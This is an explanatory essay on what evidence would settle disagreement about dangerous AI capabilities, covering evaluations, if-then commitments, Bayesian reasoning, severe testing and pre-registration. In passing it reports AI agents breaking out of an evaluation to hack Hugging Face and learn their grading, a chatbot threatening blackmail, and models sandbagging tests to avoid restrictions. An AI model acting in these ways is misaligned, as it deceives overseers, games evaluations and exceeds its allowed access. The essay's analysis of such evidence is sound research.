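# What warning signs would count as decisive evidence of dangerous AI capabilities

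## What warning signs are and whom they are meant to persuade

AI researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether advanced AI systems could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war, and about how soon. A warning sign is an observation that should raise the probability that an AI system is, or soon will be, able to cause such harm. The practical question is what evidence would persuade people who doubt the danger, and whether they would see it in time to act.

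Following the same news does not seem to be enough to make people agree about how dangerous AI is. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen followed the same events and was more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. A few weeks later Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviewed Kaplan, who discussed that year's incidents with rogue AI agents and still thought the pessimists were mistaken.

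The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public unprotected.

### Test results, incidents and trends

Most warning signs are test results, incidents or trends. A test result comes from an evaluation, a systematic assessment of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. Evaluators concentrate on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, because a new danger will probably appear in them first. In 2025, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released them anyway, with additional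 safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues report. Safeguards are measures meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users ask for, and protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft.

The testers' "could not rule out" result removed a reason for reassurance, but it is weaker evidence than seeing a novice succeed. Results also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, warns that a model that seems to lack a dangerous ability might show it if prompted differently, trained further or given more tools. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability if the testers put little effort into elicitation.

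Incidents are unplanned. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the best-known example, from 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Nobody can dismiss such an event as a contrived exercise, but people can argue for months about what caused it because the conditions weren't controlled.

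A trend is a change over time in what models can do or in how people use them. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That is slightly more than a threefold rise each year, which fits their rougher observation that agents could reliably do some half-hour programming tasks by early 2026, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year before. They also note that reports of attackers misusing AI in cyberattacks have become more frequent and more detailed. Trends give the longest notice of any warning sign. They also require the most judgment, because the reader has to decide whether the trend will continue and at what point it becomes dangerous.

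### Capability, propensity and harm

Capability is what a model can do, propensity is what it tends to do, and harm is the damage that the model, or a person using it, causes despite existing defences. People often confuse the three, and in many arguments about AI risk, one side offers evidence of capability while the other responds to a claim about harm.

Bengio and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions in their analysis of loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only by accepting extreme losses, or not at all. Three conditions must hold at once: the system is able to undermine human control, it has a propensity to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The third condition covers how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid or a bank, for example), what the AI can reach from there,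 and what it has permission to do. In misuse, by contrast, a person has the harmful intent, and the model's propensity matters mainly because it determines whether the model refuses.

One of their examples shows how much capability and propensity can differ. An early version of a leading chatbot sent a user the message "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". No one at the company had intended that, so the message was evidence about the chatbot's propensity, but it was no evidence that the chatbot could hack anybody. Just as commonly, a model may do very well on a test of hacking skill but never attack anything unless a user asks it to.

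Capability and propensity are separate, but a bad propensity can distort a measurement of capability. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. This is called sandbagging, which means that a model does worse on a test than it could, either by its own choice or because it was trained to. Anyone who cites a low score as proof of safety is assuming that the model did not sandbag.

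Propensity is also hard to establish. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research into AI scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend), rejects the argument that the stakes are so high that any kind of data should count as evidence. It argues that people who adjust their reading of the data to the importance of the outcome fall into groupthink and confirmation bias. It also treats the text in which a model works through a problem before answering as suggestive but not conclusive, because that text may reflect only part of the process that produced the answer. These cautions seem right about what to believe, but people can still take easy precautions on weak evidence without pretending that it is strong.

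Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that security experts think established cybersecurity controls and policy choices can largely contain the threat from AI agents that hack. Someone can hold this view and still accept every test result about how well the agents hack. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, goes further and blames the recent testing failures at frontier AI companies on faulty test environments, which security standards already several years old would have prevented.

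If Thallam's diagnosis is right and also applies to the Hugging Face break-in, the incident would show less about how such agents would fare against a well-secured system. It would still show that they could get into a real company's computers. It would also show that they went looking for the grading when they could have simply done the task, which weak security does not explain.

### Who doubts what

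Skeptics differ in the same way that the evidence does. Some doubt that the dangerous capability will come. Others expect it but doubt that it would lead to catastrophe. Still others accept the risk but doubt that the proposed policy is the answer. Many people hold two of these doubts at once.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. 42% of the experts agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Yet 77%, including a fair number of these doubters, thought that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and the results date from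 January 2025, which is old for this field. The survey therefore shows that some experts hold each of these doubts, but it is weak evidence of how common either is now.

Doubt about capability is the easiest to address, at least in principle, because testers can observe capability directly. Bregman (2026) writes in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that he nodded along for years when critics called AI a con or predicted that it would stop improving. He changed his mind because, in his telling, the people with the wild predictions had been right for a decade and the sensible-sounding critics had been wrong. Even if he is right about that record, the critics' mistakes he lists concern what AI would be able to do. The record is therefore a much stronger reason to trust the next forecast about capability than to trust a forecast of catastrophe, which nobody has yet had the chance to get right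 or wrong.

More test scores will do little to persuade someone who already expects powerful AI but doubts it will cause a catastrophe. The standard statement of this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to treating AI like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. To persuade someone with this view, a warning sign would have to show how AI's abilities could lead to damage, as an attack that succeeded against competent defences would.

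A large uplift would also be a warning sign. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other tools they have. Researchers measure it by comparing the performance of a group that has the model with that of a group that has only the other tools, such as internet search. Uplift is the obvious evidence to show a skeptic like Franzen, who fears what other people might do with AI and would care less about evidence that a model schemes.

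Much of the public argument seems to be about causes and forecasts rather than present facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises, then compared nearly 7,500 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk. In the average pair, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned what causes what, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and language models did the sorting, though human coders checked a portion of it. Still, the result suggests that another fact about today's models will change few minds unless it also bears on a forecast or a mechanism.

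Koçak and colleagues compare the views of two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Field puts LeCun's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero and Yampolskiy's at 99%. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, and Koçak and colleagues find that they agree on the current state of the technology. LeCun expects AI abilities to develop gradually and countermeasures to develop with them, as happened with earlier technologies. For example, a personal AI assistant would screen out manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy considers the history of countermeasures irrelevant because an existential failure would leave no chance to try again.

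A sudden jump in AI ability, or the clear failure of a countermeasure, should make LeCun doubt his position. It is harder to say what should make Yampolskiy doubt his, because he holds that no one can guarantee that highly capable AI systems will always be safe, and no number of safe years would refute that. People worried about AI, like the skeptics, should say in advance what would change their minds.

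People who accept that the risk is real but doubt the proposed policy need evidence about whether it would reduce the risk, what it would cost, and whether competitors would comply. A more frightening test result would not settle these questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also belong in this group, since they think drastic interventions could make matters worse. Thallam blames faulty test environments and so makes a modest proposal, that Congress set up a system for reporting incidents. Someone who blamed the agents' goals for the same events might want to halt training. When a policy dispute is really about values, such as how much economic growth to give up for how much safety, Koçak and colleagues expect negotiation or reframing to help more than data.

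### If-then commitments

One proposed way around the disagreement about timing is an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, with a delay if the safeguards are not ready. A company can make the promise voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it. The level of ability that triggers it is called a capability threshold. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published document that sets these thresholds and describes what happens when a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025.

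Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, gives the example of chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and fewer still also want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove the protection this scarcity provides. He therefore sets the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, at the ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give that person a substantial chance (something like more than 10%) of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. His novice has no relevant expertise, but probably has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

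If a model reaches the threshold, the developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or keep the model.

This commitment is attractive because two people can sign it even if they disagree completely about the future. Someone who expects the capability next year expects safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the commitment to require little more than running evaluations.

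It does less to answer the other doubts. A person who thinks that society's defences would hold can object that building a weapon takes more than advice. Karnofsky partly agrees, saying that tight enough restrictions on key materials and technologies, including DNA synthesis, might make such weapons infeasible even with expert help. A person who doubts the policy can point out that careful developers might keep the promise while reckless ones pressed on. For that situation he proposes an escape clause and, in the longer run, regulation, since he does not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, though on this point, at least, he argues for stricter rules than the companies would choose for themselves.

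The "if" condition is the weak part of the formula because it is hard to verify. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has such a capability, and nobody could run the full experiment, with real novices and a real weapon. He suggests a buffer, so that safeguards become due when tests suggest the capability is near. A skeptic who accepts the buffer agrees to act without proof that the model has the capability.

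## How strong evidence must be to count as decisive

People who agree to act without proof must still decide how much evidence is enough. They can use probability theory to work out how much an observation should change a given initial opinion, but the change needed to justify acting depends on what they would do differently.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Under Bayes' rule, someone who observes something new multiplies their earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. With H for the hypothesis, E for the observation and a bar for "given":

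P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. An observation that is certain to occur whether AI is dangerous or harmless is not evidence of either.

Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 0.12% chance that AI will cause a certain disaster unless someone intervenes, and a concerned person thinks the chance is 20%. Two opposed groups in a forecasting study gave these figures for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Suppose also that both people agree a particular warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 6% chance if it is not, which makes the likelihood ratio 10.

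If the sign appears, the skeptic's odds rise from about 0.0012 to 0.012, a probability of about 1.2%. The concerned person's odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of about 71%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same fact, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. The concerned person's odds are still about 208 times the skeptic's, as they were before the sign, and any evidence whose likelihood ratio they agree on will leave that multiple unchanged. Their probabilities become close only when the evidence is so strong that both are nearly certain.

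The skeptic would need a ratio of about 93 to reach 10%, and more than 800 to think the danger as likely as not. Whether an observation is decisive therefore depends on who is judging it and what level of belief it has to bring them to.

### When the sign does not appear

If seeing the sign raises the probability of danger, not seeing it must lower that probability. The sign fails to appear with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.94 if it is not, a ratio of about 0.43. Its absence therefore lowers the concerned person's probability of danger from 20% to about 9.6%.

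| | Before | Chance of seeing the sign | If it appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.12% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| Concerned person | 20% | 16.8% | 71% | 9.6% |

Yudkowsky (2007) explains in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that the probability a person holds before looking at evidence must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For the concerned person, a 16.8% chance of ending at 71.4% contributes 12 percentage points and an 83.2% chance of ending at 9.6% contributes 8, which add up to the 20% they started with. Nobody can therefore expect, on average, to become more worried, and someone who is sure that next year's models will frighten them already has reason to be frightened.

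Yudkowsky illustrates the law with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They concluded that a woman was guilty if she had led a bad life, and also if she had led a good one, because witches pretend to be virtuous. An observer who saw only one trial would not have noticed that either kind of life led to the same verdict.

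Both sides of the AI dispute can make this mistake. An evaluator who treats a model's misbehaviour in a test as evidence of scheming has to treat good behaviour in the same test as at least some evidence against it. That evidence may be very weak, because the model could be hiding something, but good behaviour can't be a second reason for alarm. Similarly, a skeptic who gives high scores no weight because models memorise the answers can't then cite low scores on the same test as proof that AI is overrated, because if a high score is equally likely whether or not the model has the ability, so is a low one.

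### Enough to believe and enough to act

A person can remain fairly sure that a danger is unreal and still have good reason to pay for a precaution, as people do when they insure a house. A simple rule is to act when

probability × share of the risk removed × loss > cost of acting

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a $1 billion precaution would halve the risk. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of disaster exceeds 2%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 17 would raise the skeptic's probability to that threshold, far less than the 93 needed to raise it to 10%.

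The sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 changes neither person's decision. It raises the skeptic's probability to only 1.2%, where the precaution is worth about $590 million, still less than it costs. The concerned person would buy the precaution at 20%, before looking for the sign, and would still buy it whether the sign appeared (71%) or failed to appear (9.6%). People in this position could argue for years about whether the sign had occurred, even though the answer wouldn't change what either of them did.

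A more accurate test could lead the skeptic and the concerned person to the same decision even if they still disagreed about how likely the danger is. Suppose a test gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. An alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 19 and would raise the skeptic's estimate to 2.2%, just over the threshold for taking the precaution. Both people would then take it, although the concerned person's estimate would be 83%. An all-clear would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 and would lower the concerned person's estimate to 1.3%, just under the threshold, so neither would take the precaution.

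Making the precaution cheaper can make evidence decisive, just as a better test can. If the precaution costs $500 million, the threshold for acting drops to 1%, and the original warning sign is enough for the skeptic.

The rule treats a loss ten times as large as exactly ten times as bad, and it leaves out both the option of acting later and the harm that waiting can cause. It also assumes that the precaution reduces the risk. People who accept the danger but reject the policy disagree with that assumption.

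### Why no single observation compels agreement

These calculations assume that both people accept the figures 0.6 and 0.06. Those figures depend on other beliefs, for example that the test measured the right thing, that the grading worked, and that the model had not seen the answers during training. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that every experiment in physics depends on such auxiliary assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that, in his view, a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with beliefs about instruments and surroundings. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of those beliefs is false, but not which.

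Duhem concluded that there are no crucial experiments, meaning single results that establish one theory and refute its rival. His example was a test of two theories of light. Light should travel faster in water than in air if it consists of particles, and slower if it consists of waves. Léon Foucault found that it travels slower. Duhem argued that this refuted the whole system that Newton and his followers had built around particles, but that physicists could have kept the particles and changed another part of the system. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, so anyone can keep a favourite belief by changing enough of the others.

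Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, proposed that an unknown planet was responsible, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. The error that time was in Newton's theory, and nobody could have known this from the form of the argument.

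Thallam likewise blames an auxiliary assumption in claiming that faulty test environments explain the recent failures at AI companies. That explanation may prove right, as the one positing Neptune did, or wrong, as the one positing Vulcan did. Test scores depend on just as many auxiliary assumptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many models may have trained on the same benchmarks used to assess them, which would inflate their scores. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a benchmark can understate real ability as easily as overstate it, depending on how much the test setting differs from the real world. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) objects to interpreting models' results with assumptions inherited from testing people, since inconsequential changes to a question can markedly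 alter a model's answer.

These doubts limit how strong a sign can be. If the skeptic thinks there is a 2% chance that some fault would produce the result when there is no danger, the result's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.02, or 50, however dramatic the result is. It can raise the skeptic's probability of danger to about 5.7% at most. To reach 10%, the skeptic would have to put the chance of a false alarm at about 1% or lower. A careful check of the equipment may therefore do more to persuade someone who starts from a very low probability than a more frightening demonstration would.

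Philosophers dispute how much further Duhem's point extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Larry Laudan's objection that people show only that the evidence leaves some choice open, then draw conclusions that require a much stronger claim. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls the thesis that evidence always underdetermines theory "little more than speculation" and blames a poor account of induction. The odds calculation partly supports them, because a person may be able to rescue a belief, but each rescue takes another improbable assumption. If three unrelated tests each have a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance that all three give false alarms is 8 in a million.

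The combined strength of two signs depends on whether the tests are independent. If they are, and each sign has a likelihood ratio of 10, the joint ratio is 100, which raises the skeptic's probability of danger to 10.7%. Suppose instead that, once the first sign has appeared, the second follows with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. The second sign then adds a factor of only 1.5, and the skeptic's probability rises to 1.8%. Multiplying 10 by 10 in that case would count much of the same evidence twice.

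Results from several AI tests can look like independent evidence when they mostly measure the same thing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a finding by Ren and colleagues that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks correlate closely with a model's general ability. Ten alarming scores may therefore show little more than that the model is more capable than the last one, and ten reassuring scores may also reflect little more than a single fact.

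People also disagree about the likelihoods. If the skeptic thinks the original sign would appear 30% of the time without any danger, the ratio falls from 10 to 2 and the skeptic's estimate ends at 0.24%. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, show how much conclusions can depend on such judgements. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope, and would generalise to real use. They settled differences by majority vote. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a term that describes the direction and quality of the evidence, not a probability.

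For one property, situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances), the verdict depended on how strict the scoring was, even with the same studies and raters. The standard scoring made situational awareness "weakly implausible", stricter scoring made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". The evidence covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it is a better guide to how people weigh such studies than to what current models can do.

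One response to disagreement is to treat the other person's judgement as evidence. Elga (2007) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that anyone who counts an adviser as a peer should give the adviser's conclusions the same weight as their own. If our two people averaged their estimates of the chance of a false alarm, 6% and 30%, they would get 18% and a ratio of 3.3. But peers would also have averaged their starting probabilities, so both would be near 10% before any sign appeared. The skeptic and the concerned person remain far apart, which suggests that each doubts the other's judgement on this subject, and a single test result will not remove that doubt.

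### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects the likelihood ratio as a sufficient measure of evidence. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018) starts from the minimal requirement that data agreeing with a claim are no evidence for it when the method would have found agreement even if the claim were false. She calls such cases "bad evidence, no test". Her full standard, in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), requires that the claim agree with the data and that there be a high probability it would have agreed less well if it were false.

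In her worked example, the water a plant discharges should have a mean temperature of no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. A hundred measurements average 152, with a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true mean is above 150 passes severely, because if it were false, at least 98% of such samples would have given a lower average. The claim that the mean is above 151 passes with a severity of 0.84, but the claim that it is above 153, the level that would be an emergency, has a severity of only 0.16. The data are therefore good evidence that the water is too hot, but not that there is an emergency. A model's test results can likewise show that it has gained some ability without showing that it has a dangerous one.

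The example of a model passing an easy test shows where the two standards agree and where they differ. Suppose the test is a set of textbook biology questions, and the claim is that the model could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. A model that could do this would pass 99% of the time, one that has the textbook knowledge but could not guide anyone would pass 95% of the time, and one that has no knowledge of biology would pass 1% of the time.

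The quiz barely tests the claim by Mayo's standard, because a model with only textbook knowledge would have failed just 5% of the time. Yet a Bayesian who compares the claim only with the hypothesis that the model knows nothing gets a likelihood ratio of 99, so the quiz alone is enough to raise our skeptic's probability for the claim above 10%. Mayo calls this the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism. In her example, one white swan is infinitely better evidence for "90% of swans are white" than for "all swans are black", but it doesn't rule out 30% or any other percentage above zero.

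She faults tests that compare two selected hypotheses, not Bayesian inference as a whole. If models without the dangerous ability are three times as likely to have textbook knowledge as to have none, they pass 71.5% of the time overall. The proper ratio is then 0.99/0.715, or about 1.4. The skeptic's estimate rises from 0.12% to 0.17% and the concerned person's from 20% to 26%, so a Bayesian who considers every alternative also finds that passing is weak evidence.

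If the model failed the same test, the concerned person's probability that it has the dangerous ability would fall from 20% to under 1%, because the chance of failing is 1% for a model with the ability and 28.5% for a model without it. But that calculation assumes that the testers brought out the model's full ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace that tests can show the least a model can do but never the most. If there is a 10% chance that a capable model would fail because of weak elicitation or sandbagging, the concerned person's probability falls only to about 9%, roughly ten times the earlier result.

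Mayo's other complaint is that a likelihood ratio doesn't reflect how the researchers arrived at the data. Suppose they try 20 unrelated tests, each with a 6% chance of a false alarm, and publish only the one that goes off. The published result has a likelihood ratio of 10, but there was a 71% chance of getting at least one such result even if there was no danger. A Bayesian can answer that the proper evidence is "at least one alarm in 20 tries", whose ratio is only about 1.4. This is correct, but it works only if the researchers reveal the other 19 tests. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in their own collection, which probably contains too many striking positive findings because null results attract less attention.

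Bayesians also have their own account of severity. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) bases it on how specific a prediction is, because a specific prediction is more likely to fail and teaches us more if it succeeds. The paper borrows an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month and another names the three days. In a 30-day month, 4,060 patterns of rain would satisfy the first theory and only one would satisfy the second. By this measure, vague predictions such as "AI will do something alarming next year" or "AI will disappoint" are nearly worthless.

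The severity requirement is the better test of whether a result should count as evidence, because people can apply it without agreeing on a starting probability. It can't settle when to act, because it gives no probability to weigh against the possible loss. Mayo herself notes that a claim can be probable before anyone has tested it well, as the existence of the Higgs particle was before about 2012. Theoretical arguments that people could lose control of AI may be in a similar position, and Uuk and colleagues say their findings do not disconfirm those arguments. But physicists had a theory with a long record of successful predictions, and no theory of dangerous AI has such a record yet.

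### Extraordinary claims and irreversible losses

Skeptics often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces the popular form of the maxim to Carl Sagan in 1979, and its ancestry to Laplace and to Hume's essay on miracles. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, applies it to people who think that humanity faces very high existential risk or who expect extremely rapid growth in AI. He argues that such claims start out unlikely, so a few suggestive considerations cannot make them probable. The arithmetic is correct, and it is why the skeptic needs a ratio of 93 to exceed 10%, while the concerned person already does without further evidence.

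The arithmetic cannot show that the claim deserves its low starting probability. Laplace defined an extraordinary event by its rarity, such as drawing the one black ball from an urn that holds a million. Deming objects that in science nobody knows what is in the urn. He prefers Hume's definition, under which a claim is extraordinary only if a mass of existing evidence directly contradicts it, and he says that being new or going against a consensus is not enough. By that definition, a forecast about a technology that has never existed before is not extraordinary, unlike a report that someone has walked on water.

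The essay *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* goes further and argues that it is not extraordinary to say AI could be harmful. That is true, but it is a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. Almost any powerful technology could be harmful, and the skeptic whose estimate is 0.12% can agree that AI could be too.

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive depend just as much on the choice of reference class. One objection to the essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* was that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any particular decade is far below 1% until evidence shows otherwise. That would be a fair starting point for someone who knew nothing about the present decade, but the speed at which AI agents have moved on to longer tasks is already some evidence that the chance for this decade is higher. The chance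 of catastrophe needs a separate estimate, because superintelligence might arrive and do no great harm.

People who favour precaution reply that the standard should depend on what is at stake. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), which is about legal personhood for AI, lists three conditions for the precautionary principle as European law and bioethics use it. The harm must be scientifically uncertain, it must be serious or irreversible, and inaction must carry more risk than proportionate preventive measures. Under the rule for action, an irreversible harm counts as a larger loss because nobody can repair it. If the loss in the example were $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the bar would fall from 2% to 0.02%. The skeptic should then buy the precaution at once, and should still want it if the sign failed to appear and their estimate fell to 0.05%.

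This argument is strong, but it justifies too much. If the loss is large enough, the rule favors acting on any probability above zero, even that of an invented disaster. No one can estimate such small probabilities reliably, either. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for AI welfare, where precaution also needs a probability threshold, and notes that anyone unsure which side of the threshold a case falls on cannot apply the principle with confidence. A skeptic whose estimate of 0.12% could just as easily be 0.01% is in that position when the threshold is 0.02%. And if a drastic measure makes matters worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear it might, the share of risk it removes is negative, and a larger loss becomes a reason against it.

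Some of the disagreement disappears once the burden of each measure is stated. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise an article in which Bommasani and sixteen others argue that "highly committal" policy should rest on a high standard of evidence. Under the rule for action, a highly committal policy imposes a large burden, so it does need a higher probability of danger to justify it. But Casper and colleagues give priority to measures that help governments identify and study risks, which are less burdensome. These measures also affect what evidence is available. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and where companies need not disclose such things, the absence of bad news is only weakly reassuring.

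The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more evidence to delay regulation, as Casper and colleagues warn. But an industry would probably ask for more evidence whether or not its product was dangerous, so the request is barely evidence of danger (its likelihood ratio is near 1). Their example of the space shuttle Challenger is more instructive. It flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on the tenth, and the successes led engineers to neglect warnings. A vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each launch would survive nine launches 39% of the time. Nine successes were therefore only about 2.6 times as likely for a perfectly safe shuttle as for one that dangerous.

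Uuk and colleagues ask regulators to adjust the evidence they expect to the type of risk, since loss of control may look less well supported than simpler dangers even when it is just as serious. They recommend sustained investment in better tests, rather than dismissing the risk or reacting with short-term alarm. Three of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Their advice is reasonable for deciding what to fund, but not for deciding what to believe, because the size of a disaster does not make a weak study stronger. Mayo allows the more serious error to determine which hypothesis a tester takes as the default, so a regulator could presume that a plant's water is too hot and ask the plant to show otherwise. She adds that this would not change what the measurements show about the temperature.

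## Writing down in advance what would change one's mind

Pre-registration means writing down, before anyone knows the result, what the testers will measure, what result will count as evidence and what will follow from it. Most arguments about what a result shows begin after everyone has seen it. A skeptic who dislikes the result can then look for a fault in the test, and someone worried about the system can object to a reassuring result on the grounds that a dangerous system would have behaved well too. With pre-registration, both can still raise these objections, but they have to do so before they know whether the result favors their view.

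The argument over the Hugging Face break-in would have been shorter if both sides had written down beforehand what would change their minds. Thallam blames faulty test environments, which would be more convincing if Thallam had written a year earlier that a break-in from a badly secured test would not count. People worried about AI capabilities have the same problem if they would have explained a year without a break-in by saying that the agents were biding their time.

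The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to the events that happened than they really had. People who sincerely misremember their forecasts in this way are hard to persuade that they were wrong.

### An experiment with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get both sides of the dispute over AI risk to agree in advance on what evidence should change each side's mind. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the method an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly before agreeing on that evidence.

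Nine of the eleven skeptics were "superforecasters", generalists with proven forecasting records, and the other two were experts. All eleven had earlier put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had suggested many of them.

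Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

For eight weeks the participants debated on a private forum and, every two weeks, in a call with someone from the other side. Together with the organisers, they produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger question. The institute turned the best ideas into 33 questions that participants spent about ten minutes on and four that they spent about an hour on. All but one concerned events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if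 the event did not happen.

They scored each crux by its value of information, which is how far a person should expect the answer to move them. With C for the crux, U for the catastrophe and base-10 logarithms:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is a standard measure of how far one probability lies from another. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and gives a crux a 35% chance of happening. They would raise their estimate to 28% if it happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. This crux scores 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217, so the crux provides about 2% as much information as certainty would. That was a good score in this study. An alarming event that hardly anyone expects scores low, because it probably won't happen and its absence would barely change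 anyone's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags and list them separately.

A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, the highest-scoring question was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade being shut down "in the wild". The next most successful question scored highest for seven pairs.

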